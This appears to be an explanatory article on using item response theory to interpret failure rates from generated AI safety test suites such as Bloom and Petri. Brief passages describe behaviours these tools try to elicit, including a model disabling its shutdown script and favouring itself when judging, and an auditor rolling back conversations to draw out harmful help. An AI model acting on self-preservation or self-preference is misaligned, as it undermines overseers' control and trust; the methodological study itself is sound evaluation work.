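# Why failure rates from generated safety tests do not carry over between evaluations

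## Failure rates, test items and the item response model

In a safety evaluation, researchers give a language model a set of test cases and judge whether each response was safe. A test case can be a single prompt, a scenario with documents and tools, or a whole simulated conversation. AI researchers call each one an item, a term from psychological testing. They report the failure rate, which is the share of items on which the model behaved unsafely. It is usually the only number from the evaluation that appears in a summary table or news story.

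The failure rate has several names. In red teaming, where testers try to draw harmful output from a model, people call it the attack success rate, meaning the proportion of attempts that a judge counts as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used it. Benchmarks often report a safety score instead, which is the fraction of items the model handled safely, so a safety score of 0.96 is a failure rate of 4%. In a newer kind of evaluation, where a language model writes the items, the failure rate is called the elicitation rate.

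A generated test suite is a set of test items that a language model has written, wholly or partly. Bloom, a tool that the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025, produces such suites (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). A researcher describes a behaviour, such as a model acting to preserve itself. A language model works out what the description covers and invents scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. It then plays the user, and any tools, in a conversation with the model under test. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and the elicitation rate is the share of conversations that scored 7 or more. In their own benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues ran three suites of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour. Two runs from the same configuration file can produce different scenarios, and Gupta and colleagues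 ask users to cite the file along with any result.

Suppose one team reports that its model failed 10% of the items in a generated suite. A second team generates its own suite from the same description of the behaviour and reports that a different model failed 40%. The second model may be less safe, but we cannot tell from the two failure rates alone. Looking at the data before it is averaged helps show why.

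### The response matrix

Researchers usually arrange the judged responses in a table with one row for each model and one column for each item, writing 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. This table is the response matrix. Here is an invented one, much smaller than any real one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
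| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| Share of models failing | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% | |

Models B and C have the same failure rate but fail different items. B fails items 5 and 6, the two items that the most models fail. C passes both but fails items 2 and 4, and every other model passes item 2. B's failure rate is zero on items 1 to 3 and two thirds on items 4 to 6, while C's is one third on each half. A team that ran only the first half would therefore call B safer, and a team that ran only the second half would call C safer, even though both calculated the failure rates correctly.

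Real models differ in the same way. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Among the 134 models with complete data, they found 41 pairs so alike in their overall results that a 40-item test could not separate them on any of the benchmarks. Those pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 of roughly 5,000 items. Some of that disagreement is noise, since a model does not always give the same answer twice, but no pair in the whole group disagreed on fewer than 284 items.

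A column of the matrix makes sense only if every model in it faced the same item. With a fixed list of prompts that takes care of itself. With generated conversations it does not, because the simulated user reacts to whatever the model under test has just said, and two models that start from one scenario can end up in rather different conversations. (Bloom does have a mode that holds the prompts fixed, for tests with a single question and a single answer.)

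### Scoring by averages

The oldest way to summarise a row is to average it. The statistics that grew up around this practice go by the name of classical test theory, and its basic model is one line:

X = T + E

X is the test taker's score. T is the true score, the average that the same test taker would get over many parallel forms of the test, and E is the error, the part of X that comes from luck on the day. Parallel forms are tests with the same content, on which each test taker has the same true score and the errors are equally large. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, credit the classical approach with some advantages: its assumptions are easy to meet, its calculations are simple, and it works with fairly small samples. Test developers used it to build every important test until the end of the 1960s.

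The weakness of T is that it depends on the particular test. The same person has a lower true score on a harder form, and the drop is not due to bad luck. The usual statistic for an item, the share of test takers who fail it, depends in turn on who took the test. In the table above, 60% of the models fail item 5, but the figure falls to 33% if D and E, the two least safe models, are left out.

In the early 1950s, the psychometrician Frederic Lord argued that people's scores on a test depend on which items they get, while the ability the test is meant to measure stays the same. He wanted a way to infer that ability from the scores.

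### The Rasch and 2PL models

Item response theory is the family of statistical models that came out of that effort. Where classical theory models the total, item response theory models each cell of the matrix. It gives every test taker a number θ (theta) and every item a number b, on the same scale, and uses the distance between them to work out the chance of a 1. When the test takers are language models and a 1 means a safe response, θ is the model's safety ability and b is the item's difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance is

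P(safe) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. An item's difficulty b is therefore the safety ability θ at which a model has an even chance of passing it. More models fail items with a higher b.

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a second number for each item, its discrimination a:

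P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises as safety ability rises. Suppose an item has b = 0.5 and a = 1, and a model has θ = 1.5. The difference between θ and b is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model has a 73% chance of responding safely and a 27% chance of failing. A less safe model at θ = −0.5 has a 27% chance of responding safely. If a is 2 instead, the two models' chances of responding safely become 88% and 12%, so the item separates them far better even though its difficulty is the same. If a is close to zero, every model has about a 50% chance of passing, and the item gives almost no information about any of them.

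The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the Rasch model in a 1960 book. In its original form, as set out in Rasch (1961), *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, each person has one positive number and each item has another, and their product gives the odds of a correct answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into the θ − b of the modern formula, where b is the negative logarithm of the item's number. Rasch cared most that the two sets of numbers can be estimated separately. An analyst can estimate the item difficulties without knowing people's abilities, by using each person's total of correct answers instead, and can similarly estimate the abilities without knowing the difficulties. Allan Birnbaum worked out the logistic models with more parameters in technical reports of 1957 and 1958. Lord (1980), *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing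 Problems*, is a textbook on the field that starts from classical test theory.

The Rasch model gives models B and C the same θ because they took the same six items and each passed four. Which four they passed makes no difference. When models take the same items, failing an easy item lowers θ no more than failing a hard one. Under the 2PL model, each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, a, so θ depends on the sum of a over the items passed. If items 5 and 6 have a = 2 and the rest have a = 1, B's sum is 4 and C's is 6, so C gets the higher θ. If items 2 and 4 are the ones with a = 2 instead, B gets the higher θ.

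Researchers have not agreed on whether the Rasch model or the 2PL suits language models better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted both models to 22 datasets covering capabilities and safety, and found that the 2PL predicted held-out responses no better than the Rasch model. They suspect that they had too few language models to estimate the 2PL's extra parameters well. The two findings are compatible, because items can differ in discrimination even when there is too little data to measure the differences well. A three-parameter model also allows for lucky guesses, which makes sense for multiple-choice questions but much less for free-form answers.

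### What "ability" and "difficulty" mean for safety

"Ability" is an awkward word for this. It comes from school exams, where θ stood for something like skill at arithmetic. A model that declines to help with a fraud can usually write the fraudulent email, and the evaluation measures how readily it does so. Safety ability is therefore a propensity, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic tendency to behave in some way and distinguishes from a capability.

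They also object to using the standard formulas for tendencies. In the Rasch and 2PL models, a higher θ always means a better chance of passing. That suits arithmetic, but a language model can have too much of many tendencies as well as too little, and for those they propose a hill-shaped curve instead of a rising one. The rising curve is reasonable for a suite made up entirely of harmful requests, provided the reader remembers that a language model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have the highest θ.

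So the meaning of θ depends on what a 1 in the matrix stands for. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a 1 on most of the benchmarks of harmful requests means the model refused, while a 1 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, means it answered. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, as one of six safety benchmarks. It scored correct answers as unsafe, so a model can earn a high "safety ability" on that benchmark by knowing very little biology.

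An item's difficulty, b, means very little unless it is reported with the group of models used to calibrate it. Adding 10 to every θ and every b changes no probability, because the formula uses only the differences between them. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and analysts usually set zero at the average of the models they tested. A model one unit above that average has an even chance of passing an item with b = 1. If the same item is calibrated on a safer group of models, its b is lower. If the formula fits the data, the distances between items stay the same when the group changes, apart from a possible change of unit in the 2PL model. Hambleton and Jones regard this invariance as the most important difference between the two theories, but they say it holds only where the item response model fits the data.

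### A rate depends on the model and on the items

When every model takes the same items, ranking them by θ gives almost the same order as ranking them by safety score. Spagliardi and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between the two on each of their six benchmarks. The visible difference was among the safest models, which θ spread further apart. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, and their θ values ran from 1.19 to 6.06. But a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses and a score of 0.999 means one, so the position of the safest models depends on only a few failures.

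The formulas matter once the items differ. Truong and colleagues used a model's responses to 50 questions to predict its responses to 50 others, either from its average score or from its θ and the difficulties of the new questions. They measured how often the predictions ranked a question the model passed above one it failed. The θ method scored 0.78 and the average scored 0.5, the same as guessing. The comparison is a little unfair, because an average gives every question the same prediction and so cannot rank them. But this is also why an average is a poor basis for predicting results on a new set of items. Truong and colleagues single out the attack success rate as a case where this causes problems, because attackers often adjust the difficulty of their prompts to the model they are attacking.

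A failure rate depends on both the model and the items. The model with θ = 1.5 fails 27% of the time on items with b = 0.5 and a = 1, but 73% of the time on items with b = 2.5 and the same a. A difference in item difficulty could also explain the two teams' rates of 10% and 40%. If all the items within each suite were equally difficult and had a = 1, a failure rate of 10% would put the first model 2.2 units above its items, and a rate of 40% would put the second model 0.4 units above its own. Two equally safe models would produce these rates if the second suite were 1.8 units harder than the first. Both teams generated new items, so unless they also measured the difficulties on a common scale, neither can tell whether the second suite was that much harder.

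## How item difficulty sets the failure rate

It was easy to work out that the second suite would have to be 1.8 units harder, because every item within a suite had the same difficulty. Real suites mix easy and hard items, and a model has a different chance of failing each one. Its expected failure rate is the average of those chances:

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ [1 − σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))]

The sum runs over the n items in the suite, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the discrimination and difficulty of item i. For example, suppose a suite has three items with a = 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 2. A model with θ = 1 has an 11.9% chance of failing the first, 26.9% the second and 73.1% the third, so its expected failure rate is 37.3%.

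In a generated suite, the n items are only some of those that the generator (the language model that writes the items, with its instructions and settings) could have produced. The item population is the whole range of possible items, with the probability of each. Averaging over it gives the failure rate to expect on a fresh suite:

F(θ) = Σ p(a, b) × [1 − σ(a(θ − b))]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that the generator produces an item with discrimination a and difficulty b, and the sum runs over all combinations of a and b. The model under test affects F only through θ, and p depends only on how the items were produced. If the generator starts producing harder items, F rises even though the model has not changed.

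### Two models on easy and hard items

Suppose one model has θ = 1 and a safer one has θ = 2. Easy items have b = −1, hard items have b = 2, and all items have a = 1. The table gives the expected failure rates for suites with different shares of hard items.

| Share of hard items | Model with θ = 1 | Model with θ = 2 | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 points | 2.51 | 2.72 |
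| 10% | 18.0% | 9.3% | 8.8 points | 1.95 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 27.4% | 15.1 points | 1.55 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 67.0% | 45.5% | 21.5 points | 1.47 | 2.43 |
| 100% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 points | 1.46 | 2.72 |

The difference between the two models' failure rates more than triples from the top row to the bottom, while the ratio falls from 2.51 to 1.46. A team could truthfully report that the safer model fails 60% less often if it tested only easy items, or 32% less often if it tested only hard ones. The ratio of 2.51 could not hold on the hard items, because the safer model fails 50% of them and 2.51 times 50% is more than 100%.

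The odds ratio between two models stays the same however hard the items are, provided the items have the same discrimination. The odds of failing are the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing, which equals e^(b − θ) when a = 1. Dividing the first model's odds by the second's cancels b and leaves e^(2 − 1), or 2.72. If a is 2, the odds ratio for these two models is e², or 7.39. Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, discuss the same property in medical trials, where a single odds ratio, unlike a single risk ratio, can hold across groups of patients with very different risks.

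In the half-and-half suite, however, the odds ratio is 1.96, which is lower than on either kind of item alone. This is because the suite's odds are calculated from its failure rate, which is an average of the chances of failure on each item. The model with θ = 1 has log-odds of failure of −2 on easy items and 1 on hard ones. The midpoint is −0.5, but the model's 42.5% failure rate on the mixed suite corresponds to −0.30. For the model with θ = 2, the midpoint is −1.5, but its 27.4% failure rate corresponds to −0.98. Mixing moves both models towards zero, or even odds, and moves the safer model more because it starts further away. The difference between their log-odds shrinks from 1 to 0.674, and e^0.674 is 1.96.

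Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Campbell and Jansen give the example of a treatment that multiplies the odds of lung disease by 0.61 for both smokers and non-smokers. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the logarithm of the odds ratio is about 15% closer to zero than in either group alone. They expect the effect to be small compared with sampling error in most medical work, but recommend checking for it when baseline risks differ by more than one or two units of log-odds. The easy and hard items here differ by three units. Mixing them can bring the odds ratio closer to 1 but cannot push it past 1, as *Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains, so the safer model still looks safer.

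If both models took the same items, an analyst can recover 2.72 from the mixed suite's response matrix by dividing the number of items that only the less safe model failed by the number that only the safer model failed. For 100 items, half of them hard, the expected counts are 23.95 and 8.81, and their ratio is 2.72. Under the Rasch model, this works for any mix of difficulties, as long as one model's luck on an item is independent of the other's. The analyst learns the distance between two models without knowing how hard any item is, which is the kind of separation Rasch cared about. The two failure rates alone are not enough, since they do not show which items each model failed.

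### When the models take different suites

If the less safe model takes the easy suite and the safer model takes the hard one, the less safe model fails 11.9% of its items and the safer model fails 50%. Anyone who compares only those two figures will wrongly conclude that the safer model is much less safe than the other.

Truong and colleagues ran a similar test on real data. From each dataset they drew 50 subsets of easy questions and 50 of hard ones, each with 100 questions. They then scored one language model that they had left out when estimating the difficulties. Its average on a subset was often far from its average on the full dataset, but its θ, estimated from the same responses and the known difficulties, stayed around the full-dataset value. Correcting scores this way requires knowing the difficulty of the questions.

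Models also answer different items when a benchmark grows. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding problems from current contests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, some older models took the first 713 or 880 problems, while newer ones took all 1,055. If the later problems are harder, the newer models' averages understate their improvement over the older models.

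### The order of the models

The ranking of two models by expected failure rate does carry over between suites, provided that both models take every suite. In the Rasch and 2PL models, a higher θ lowers the chance of failing each item, as long as all the discriminations are positive, so it also lowers the average. The model with θ = 2 therefore has the lower expected failure rate in every row of the table, and would in any other mix of items.

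This lets evaluators test whether a single θ per model is enough. If two models swap places between two shared suites, and chance cannot explain the swap, no single pair of θ values fits both results. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of language models with nearly equal totals whose order reverses from one task to another.

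Chance can explain many changes in ranking, though. Models B and C in the invented response matrix swapped places between the first three items and the last three, but one different response in each half would have been enough to undo the swap. Suppose two models are tested on 100 items, have about the same failure rate and get different results on 30 of them. The standard error of the difference between their failure rates is then about 5.5 percentage points. Chance is enough to explain a 4-point lead on one suite that becomes a 4-point deficit on the next, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a 15-point lead that becomes a 15-point deficit.

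A stable order is weaker evidence that safety has a single component. Two models that differ greatly in safety could keep their order on every suite even if safety had several components. The order also doesn't show how far apart the models are, which developers often want to know after trying to make a model safer.

### Why more items do not solve the problem

Evaluators usually reduce sampling error by adding items, and they report a confidence interval to show how much remains. For the model with θ = 1 and a generator that writes easy and hard items equally often, the expected failure rate is 42.5%. The 95% margin of error is about ±9.7 percentage points with 100 items and about ±1 point with 10,000.

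But the larger suite only gives a better estimate of the failure rate for that generator, 42.5%. If a second generator writes hard items 90% of the time, the same model's expected failure rate on those tests is 67.0%, and adding more items from the first generator will not bring the estimate closer to 67.0%.

Running the same items again helps even less. If the team repeats its 100 items many times, random variation in the responses averages out, and the team learns the model's expected failure rate on those items almost exactly. But the margin of error for all the items the generator could produce never falls below about 6 points, because another 100 items could easily contain 40 or 60 hard ones.

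Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call these two targets benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. They analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for uncertainty about which questions were chosen. According to NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither interval accounts for a change to a different population of questions. Two teams using different generators can therefore each report a correct interval for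 generalized accuracy, and the intervals can be far apart even if the models are equally safe.

### Benchmarks as distributions of difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 25 popular benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They write a benchmark score as the integral of a model's success rate at each level of difficulty, weighted by the share of items at that level. This is the population formula above, with successes in place of failures and the benchmark's own items in place of the population. The benchmarks all test capabilities such as mathematics, coding, science and medicine rather than safety, but the argument does not depend on what the items measure.

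Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulties for 21 of the benchmarks by running 12 language models, with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times on each item. For the four benchmarks of agent tasks, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models, with one run per item. They fitted a Rasch model to each benchmark, adding a guessing term for multiple-choice questions, and rescaled the difficulties so that the easiest item was at 0 and the hardest at 1. Twelve models is a small panel, but when they left out one model at a time and refitted, the new difficulties always had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the originals.

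They also compared the Rasch model with the 2PL, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The criterion favoured the Rasch model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and the 2PL fits were unstable on the other four. This may be because there were too few language models, which may also explain Truong and colleagues' similar result.

Sun and colleagues then measured how far each benchmark is from a target distribution of difficulty, using the average distance its items would have to move along the 0-to-1 scale to match the target. With an even spread as the target, the mismatch was 0.10 or more on 10 of the 25 benchmarks. It ranged from 0.036 on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 agent tasks, to 0.178 on ScienceQA, a set of 4,241 science questions, so a benchmark with many items can still be unevenly spread. Sun and colleagues recommend the even spread only as a default for evaluators who do not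 know which difficulties matter to them. This default is somewhat fragile because a single very hard item stretches the scale and moves all the others towards the easy end.

Their main theorem limits how much a mismatch can distort a comparison between two models. The gap between the models' scores on the benchmark can differ from the gap on the target distribution by at most L times the mismatch, where L is the maximum rate at which that gap changes with difficulty. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has a mismatch of 0.164, so if L is 1, the gap measured there could be off by as much as 16.4 percentage points. The limit also includes a second term for chance, which is 4.3 points at 95% confidence for 500 problems with eight runs each. More runs shrink the second term but do not change the first.

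The theorem also guarantees that two models keep their order if their gap on the target distribution is larger than this limit. If the gap is smaller, the order could flip, because the theorem allows a model's success rate to depend on difficulty in almost any way, and one model can be better on easy items and worse on hard ones. The rule that order carries over assumes the Rasch model, which doesn't allow such a reversal. If the Rasch model were exactly right, a mismatch could change the size of a gap but never its direction.

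The benchmark data fall in between. Sun and colleagues compared pairs of models on individual items and counted how often the model with the lower overall score did better. This happened in 4% of comparisons on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and in 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Some of the difference is probably noise, since they ran each AIME24 problem 32 times and each MedQA question only four times.

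They also tested whether changing the mix of difficulties changes the ranking. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they removed items until the rest were spread more evenly across difficulty levels, ranked the 12 models again, and compared the result with a ranking based on the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random left it at 0.895. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Across the other seven, the average rose from about 0.93 to 0.95, so the mix had fairly little effect on most of these rankings.

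A model can also improve without its score changing. On 8 of the 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found a gap in item difficulty that covered at least a tenth of the scale. If training improves a model only on problems within that gap, its score may not change, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the test. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items to fill such gaps, and checked the difficulty of each new item by running the 12 models on it. Adding three new items per benchmark reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

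They advise treating a leaderboard as a comparison under the benchmark's own weighting of difficulties, and checking whether that weighting suits the intended use. An evaluator can check this for a fixed benchmark with published difficulties, but the weighting of a newly generated suite is unknown until someone has run enough models on its items to estimate it.

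## How the generator shapes the items

The generator determines the mix of easy and hard items in a generated suite. In Bloom, the generator consists of a configuration file, which Gupta and colleagues call the seed, and the language models specified in it. The seed contains the description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, the model to use at each stage, the length of the conversations and various smaller settings. Bloom then runs four stages: understanding, ideation, rollout and judgment. A setting at any of the first three could change the items' difficulty, b, or discrimination, a.

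Gupta and colleagues report elicitation rates and average scores but did not fit an item response model, so the comments below about difficulty and discrimination are an interpretation of their results.

### From a description to scenarios

In the understanding stage, a language model reads the description and the examples. It explains what the behaviour is, how it comes about and why it matters, and it summarises each example. The models at later stages receive the explanation and summaries, which keep them on topic and make them less likely to refuse.

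The wording of the description could easily affect difficulty. A broad description of self-preservation might cover a model that politely argues against its shutdown as well as one that disables the shutdown script. More models would argue than disable the script, so scenarios written from the broad description would probably have a higher b.

The examples given to the generator also affect the items it writes. Gupta and colleagues studied self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally. Anthropic had already tested for this by showing a model several pieces of work, labelling one as the model's own, and asking it to pick the best. When Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom one example in this format, the elicitation rate rose, and further examples added little. Without any examples, Claude Opus 4.1, the Anthropic model that wrote the scenarios, produced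 subtler tests. In one, the model under test had to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method similar to Claude's. Models failed these subtler items less often, so the items had a lower b. They may also have had a lower a, because a biased model that misses the hint cannot favour itself.

In the ideation stage, a language model turns the explanation into scenarios. Each scenario describes the situation, the simulated user, the tools, an example of how the behaviour might appear, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model under test receives before the conversation).

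Gupta and colleagues tested this stage on political bias. In their baseline, Opus 4.1 wrote 100 political questions, and another model classified them by type, topic and political slant. The researchers then changed one setting at a time and ran each version three times. Almost all of the questions from OpenAI's GPT-5 were neutral. xAI's Grok 4 wrote more questions with a strong Democratic slant than any other model, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote many more with a strong conservative slant. Most questions from Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 asked for opinions, while most from GPT-5 and Kimi K2 were about policy. The range of topics hardly changed.

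Other settings also changed the slant. Adding two example questions, one from each side of politics, made the questions more charged in both directions. Letting the model search the web, with a suggestion to look at the two main US parties' websites, made the questions neutral and heavily focused on policy. According to the main text, reasoning effort had no meaningful effect on the scenarios, but according to the appendix, turning off extended reasoning spread the questions almost evenly across the political spectrum.

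Charged questions are probably harder to answer neutrally than neutral ones, so the suite GPT-5 wrote may be easier than the one Grok 4 wrote. But Gupta and colleagues classified only the questions in this experiment, not any model's answers, so the size of the effect on failure rates is unknown.

### From scenarios to conversations

In the rollout stage, a language model turns each scenario into a conversation, starting with the system prompt and the first message. The conversation ends when it reaches the maximum length or the rollout model decides the behaviour has appeared.

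Gupta and colleagues used deliberately added quirks to test the effect of the rollout model. For each of ten quirks, they made a second version of an ordinary Claude model by describing the quirk in its system prompt. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion. When they read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so Bloom's items were not at fault.

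Four different rollout models then ran the same 50 scenarios for three of the quirks, with Opus 4.1 as the judge each time. One quirk was to become peppier as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the rollout model, the quirky version scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one on the 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points higher with each of the other three. The same scenarios produced very different items depending on the rollout model.

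Lower discrimination (a) or lower difficulty (b) could explain the smaller gap. Suppose the quirky version has θ = −2 and the ordinary one has θ = 2. On items with a = 1 and b = 0, the quirky version fails 88% of the time and the ordinary one 12%. If a drops to 0.1, they fail 55% and 45% of the time. If a stays at 1 and b drops to −5, they fail 5% and 0.1% of the time. Gupta and colleagues write that GPT-5 barely brought out the peppy behaviour, which suggests low failure rates for both versions and therefore a lower b.

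The last stage, judgment, scores each transcript. It comes after the conversation, so it cannot change what the model under test faced, although a judge's errors do change the failure rate. According to *Pipeline*, by the nonprofit Meridian Labs, which maintains Bloom, the ideation stage in the current version now also writes the judge's scoring guide. A different ideation model can therefore change both the items and the standard for failing them.

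### Which settings change the ranking

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether Bloom's settings change how the models rank. They measured self-preferential bias in four Claude models and varied the number of examples, the conversation length and the reasoning effort of the models running the evaluation. They summarised the agreement between the resulting rankings with the statistic Kendall's W.

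To calculate W, an analyst ranks the models under each setting and adds up each model's ranks. If every setting gives the same order, the totals are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. If the rankings cancel out, all the totals are equal and W is 0. The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average. For example, if five settings all rank four models in the same order, the totals are 5, 10, 15 and 20. S is then 125, and W is 1,500/1,500 = 1.

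Even random rankings give W an expected value of 1/m. W also determines the average rank correlation between pairs of settings, which is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). The table adds both figures to the published results.

| What varied | Settings | Kendall's W | p-value | W expected by chance | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Maximum number of turns | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
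| Reasoning effort | four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Gupta and colleagues report that the rankings were mostly robust to the number of examples and conversation length, but more sensitive to reasoning effort. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of self-preference in nearly all configurations.

Much of the agreement may come from Sonnet 4.5 alone. If it always comes last and the other three models have the same average rank, W is still 0.6. So if Sonnet 4.5 came last for every number of examples and every conversation length, the order of the other three was no more consistent than chance would predict. The W of 0.38 is too low for Sonnet 4.5 to have come last at all four levels of reasoning effort, unless it tied with another model. The safest reading is that Bloom reliably identified the least biased of these four models but did not reliably rank the rest.

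Bloom also ranked the four models in the same order as Anthropic's earlier test of self-preference, using four examples modelled on that test. The scores were not comparable, because Anthropic reported how much more often a model chose an option when it was labelled as the model's own, while Bloom reports the share of conversations in which the model favoured itself.

### What the seed keeps constant

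Running Bloom again with the same seed usually gives a similar elicitation rate, even though the scenarios can be new. Gupta and colleagues found that rates mostly varied little between the three suites in each of their main benchmarks. In a separate test with five repeats, self-preservation varied more than the other behaviours. They attribute this to longer conversations and to GPT-5, the judge in that test, which often gave the same transcript different scores.

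We would expect stable failure rates if the seed fixes the item population and each run draws a new sample from it. If a model fails 30% of that population, its failure rate on suites of 100 independent items has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. But agreement between runs from one seed does not show that a different seed would give the same rate, just as adding items from one generator does not show what rate another generator would give.

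This is why the advice to cite the seed is useful. Another team that has the seed can draw from the same population, at least while the models it names are still available. If the team also has the scenarios, it can rerun them instead of generating new ones, and Meridian Labs recommends keeping them for this purpose. Even then, the conversations depend on the tested model's replies.

The population of items can also depend on which model is being tested. For the self-preference benchmark, Gupta and colleagues told the models running the evaluation the name of the model under test, because a scenario about self-preference has to mention the right model. Two models tested from the same seed therefore received items that mentioned different models.

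### Variants of one scenario

A suite of 50 items can contain less information than 50 distinct scenarios would, because some items may be variations of the same scenario. Bloom's diversity setting is the number of distinct scenarios divided by the number of items. At a diversity of 0.2, a suite of 50 items has 10 distinct scenarios, and the ideation model makes four variations of each.

Altered versions of a scenario are probably similar in difficulty. Gupta and colleagues measured how much scores varied within groups of five variants. Scores varied little in groups with a high or low average, and most in groups with an average near the middle. They found the same pattern when they ran each of 50 unaltered scenarios five times. Arithmetic explains part of this pattern, because five scores cannot average close to 10 unless nearly all of them are high. But if variants had nothing in common,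 groups would rarely score high throughout or low throughout.

This makes the failure rate less certain than it would be with the same number of independent items. For example, the model with θ = 1 had an expected failure rate of 42.5% under the earlier generator that wrote easy and hard items equally often. With 50 independent items, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points. With 10 scenarios and five equally difficult versions of each, it is about ±22 points, roughly the same as with 20 independent items. An evaluator can account for this by averaging the results within each scenario and then calculating the margin from the 10 averages.

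Variants also make estimates of θ less reliable. Item response models assume that a model's responses to different items are independent, given its θ and the items' a and b. A model trained on many medical conversations might handle all five versions of a hospital scenario well. An analyst who counts these as five independent passes will overestimate θ and be too confident in the estimate.

Variants are still a good way to find out what makes an item hard. In the current version of Bloom, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, an evaluator can ask for a particular change to a scenario, such as making the user in it desperate or hurried. Making two such changes to each of five scenarios produces 15 items, including the five originals. Comparing each variant with its original shows the effect of the change more precisely than comparing two unrelated sets of scenarios, because most of the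 scenario stays the same.

### Items that adapt to the model

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives the model running the conversation much more freedom. A researcher writes a short instruction, and this model, called the auditor, plans a scenario, writes the system prompt, invents the tools and plays the user. A judge model then scores the transcript on many kinds of behaviour. The first release came with 111 instructions, which Anthropic used to test 14 models.

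The auditor chooses each message after reading the last reply, and it can roll the conversation back to an earlier point to try something else. The model under test keeps no record of the abandoned attempt, but the auditor does. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of an auditor playing someone near the start of a manic episode, who has been awake for two days and wants help with a plan to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. If the model urges caution, the auditor can roll back, leave out the savings and ask for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. A model that helps with the original plan may never receive the softer request. Two models tested with the same instruction can therefore have no items in common.

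This tends to hide differences between models. Suppose the auditor's opening message has b = 0 and a = 1. A model with θ = 1 fails it 27% of the time, and a safer model with θ = 2 fails it 12% of the time. If the auditor reacts to the safer model's refusals by finding a message with b = 1 and the same a, that model fails the new message 27% of the time. The two models then look equally safe, even before we count the extra attempt. Some computerised exams also give stronger candidates harder questions, but they choose from questions of known difficulty and adjust the score for it, whereas nobody knows the difficulty of a message that an auditor has just made up.

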